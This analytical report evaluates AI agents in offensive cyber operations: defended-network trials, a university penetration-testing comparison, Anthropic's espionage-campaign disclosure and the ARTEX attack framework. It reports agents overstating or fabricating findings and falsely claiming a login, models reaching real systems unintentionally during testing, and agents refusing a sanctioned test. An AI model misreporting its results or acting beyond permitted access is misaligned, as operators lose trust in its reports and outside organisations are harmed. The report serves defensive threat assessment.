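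On the company network, with the same attacker and layout, the choice of defender did affect the outcome. The attacker compromised an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. Balassone and colleagues attribute this mainly to alias2-mini's failure to change the preset passwords on the network's security tools. In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker used such passwords to take over the defender's monitoring software, and could then issue commands that looked like ordinary administration.

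### Detection without expulsion

Scans and repeated login failures were the most common reasons the defenders noticed an attack, so redundant actions do carry the risk that the model assumes. But noticing the attacker often did the defender little good. The fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in the run where the attacker went on to compromise 12 machines. In another run, the attacker gained control of the company's whole account system in 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. (The paper's text says that three attacks went undetected, but its table lists four.)

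The d in the formula is therefore the chance that the defenders both detect the attacker and remove it, not the chance of detection alone. In one run on the military network, the attacker made more than 80,000 attempts to guess passwords and alias2-mini did not detect any of them, so d was close to zero for that attacker. The guessing still failed because p was also close to zero.

Changing the preset passwords before the attack was the most effective defence that Balassone and colleagues observed. In the formula, this lowers p, the attacker's chance of success per attempt, instead of raising d, the chance of expulsion. Halving p has the same effect on s as doubling d. A company that can't afford staff to watch its network at night can therefore get some of the same protection by making each attempt less likely to work.

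None of the attackers used the usual methods of hiding their traffic, although the prompts included groups known for stealth. Models may not be very good at evasion yet, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only about half of Irregular's evasion challenges. But an attacker that tried to hide would probably be harder to detect than these were.

### How well an AI defender replaces a security team

The AI defenders had some advantages that a company's staff would not. They knew to prepare half an hour before the attack began, and they could change any password without disturbing anyone because the network had no real users. One defender changed more than 30 passwords, which would lock employees out of their accounts if a company's security team did it without warning.

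The AI defenders also had serious handicaps. A good team knows its own network and can recognise an unusual login, while these agents had 30 minutes to learn theirs. They also made mistakes that an experienced administrator should avoid. One defender's script for securing the Windows workstations left behind a readable password, which the attacker found and used. Another defender caused five incidents by tightening the settings too aggressively. It is hard to say whether a typical human team would have done better overall, and the answer would depend heavily on the team.

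The two studies give stronger evidence that opposition matters than of how much it matters. Both come largely from Alias Robotics, which makes the attack software and alias2-mini. In the defended company and military runs that *Synthetic APTs* reports, no attacker used a model newer than Opus 4.6. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that defenders will keep pace because both sides use the same models. That is plausible, but showing it would require tests across several generations of models.

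The detection times suggest how long a defender might have had to respond on Zero Energy. When the AI defenders noticed an attacker at all, they took about two hours at most. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy lasted over five hours, and its median run lasted over 15. Defenders who noticed as quickly would have had more than three hours to respond to the fastest run and about 13 for the median one. This assumes that the Astra models are as noisy as Opus 4.6, which nobody has established.

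### Agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a test on the live network of a large research university's computer science department, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for weaknesses, starting with the access of an ordinary student. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and scored the agents on their first ten hours.

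The researchers built their own agent, ARTEMIS. One part supervises the test and starts other agents to follow up several leads at once, and another tries to confirm each finding before reporting it. They ran it once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. The mixed version came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals, in a ranking that gave more points for serious weaknesses and difficult attacks.

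ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the professionals. The table assumes ten hours of work at each hourly rate, and $60 an hour for a professional.

| Tester | Valid findings out of all reports | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | $18 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 9 of 11 | $59 | $66 |
| Average professional | 6.9 of 7.1 | $60 | $87 |

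The 82 per cent rate of valid reports and the $18 hourly cost in the paper's summary belong to different versions of ARTEMIS. The GPT-5 version costs $18 an hour, but only 55 per cent of its reports were valid. The mixed version reached 82 per cent but costs more than three times as much to run. Someone also has to check every report. If each check costs more than about $58, or roughly an hour of a professional's time, the mixed version becomes cheaper per valid finding.

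The other agents did much worse. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. Incalmo, which had done very well on simulated networks with Claude Sonnet 4, ran on GPT-5 here. It got stuck in early exploration and found nothing, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid task plan. The change of model may also have contributed, but the result still shows that success on a simulated network can transfer poorly to a real one.

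ARTEMIS had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a tool for controlling Windows machines through a web page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same tool and moved on. However, its reliance on text commands helped it with an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to open. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS broke into it.

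When Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. So it could carry out the attacks but hadn't identified where to make them, which fits Deng and colleagues' analysis of long attacks.

The university's network was real, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher also watched every agent and could stop it. In the formula, d was close to zero. The study had only one run per version, so it also doesn't show how consistently ARTEMIS would do this well.

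### False reports of success

In one case, ARTEMIS wrongly reported that it had logged in to a web page with a default password, because the server had answered with the code for a successful request. The server had actually rejected the password and sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it.

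Claude often overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported obtaining login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The figures are Anthropic's own and concern the misuse of its product, and the models used are now more than a year old.

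On a defended network, an attacker can't weed out false findings without risk, because each attempt to use one may raise an alarm. Suppose that five of an agent's 11 findings are false, as with the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, and that each failed attempt to use one carries a 5 per cent risk of expulsion. An agent that tried all five would have a 23 per cent chance of being expelled (1 − 0.95^5).

### The speed of recent attacks

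In July 2026, the security company Cato Networks claimed that GPT-5.5 had gained administrator control of a simulated company network in about 40 minutes from a single prompt. The run drew on lessons from six earlier experiments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain, Researchers Claim*, which gives no success rate and mentions no defenders. Cato Networks sells protection against such attacks, and its figure is best read as a vendor's claim about an agent's speed under favorable conditions.

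There is now more evidence from actual intrusions. ARTEX, a free harness for penetration testing, appeared in July 2026, and criminals and state-backed groups soon adopted it. An operator gives it a target and a goal, and its agents plan and carry out the attack. Shivam writes in *ARTEX explained* that the operator can follow progress on a dashboard and step in when necessary.

The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The FBI notes that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that can set off alarms, but works so quickly that defenders have little time to respond. Attackers also don't need the best models. On the servers that investigators examined, the most common choice was DeepSeek's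 Flash family, which is cheap and showed no sign of refusing work described as penetration testing.

The "under three hours" figure describes only some of the attacks, presumably the quicker ones, and there is no matching figure for failed attempts. One case gives a rough success rate. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. If nine is close to the true number, the group got into fewer than one in 20 of its targets.

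Reports also differ on the number of victims in an attack through the software company ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine says the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. iAfrica says the attackers tried to get into that many, and that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised.

Microsoft found that ARTEX relies on common, existing tools and adds no new attack techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Its success suggests that many organisations still have well-known weaknesses. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models also reached real organisations' systems unintentionally during testing in 2026.

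### Whether laboratory results overstate the threat

Laboratory success could overstate the threat because most test networks have no defenders. An agent can scan every machine and guess passwords for hours without consequence, so its success rate counts runs in which competent defenders would have expelled it. In the model above, a 10 per cent risk of expulsion per attempt stops about three-quarters of the five-stage attacks.

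The opposite argument is that laboratory tests understate what attackers can achieve, because they run an agent alone against one chosen target. A person can correct an agent that is stuck or has reported a false success, as GTG-1002's operators could. According to Help Net Security, AISI says human steering could improve on the Zero Energy results, though it did not measure by how much. An attacker can also retry and look for organisations with weaker protection than the test network.

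The choice of targets probably matters most. In the table's last row, where defenders expel half of the remaining attackers at each stage, an agent completes a five-stage attack only 3 per cent of the time. If outcomes were independent, it would still have about a 96 per cent chance of completing the attack against at least one of 100 similar organisations. A government responsible for all 100 could not reasonably regard that agent as a small threat, even if a single company could.

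The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh's response to the Zero Energy results, supports both arguments. Infosecurity Magazine reports Haigh as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

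These statements are compatible because they concern different networks. For poorly protected organisations, the ARTEX intrusions are stronger evidence than any laboratory result, and they suggest that the threat is real even with cheap models and noisy methods. The evidence for well-monitored networks is much more limited. The tests with AI defenders suggest that good preparation can contain a model like Opus 4.6, but they don't show whether it would contain the Astra models.

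Haigh's advice covers both parts of the formula. Fixing weaknesses within hours and taking unnecessary systems off the internet reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. Continuous monitoring and a rehearsed plan for isolating machines raise the chance of expelling an attacker who gets in. If an attack takes only three hours, defenders have little time to detect and expel the attacker unless somebody has the authority to disconnect a machine at once.
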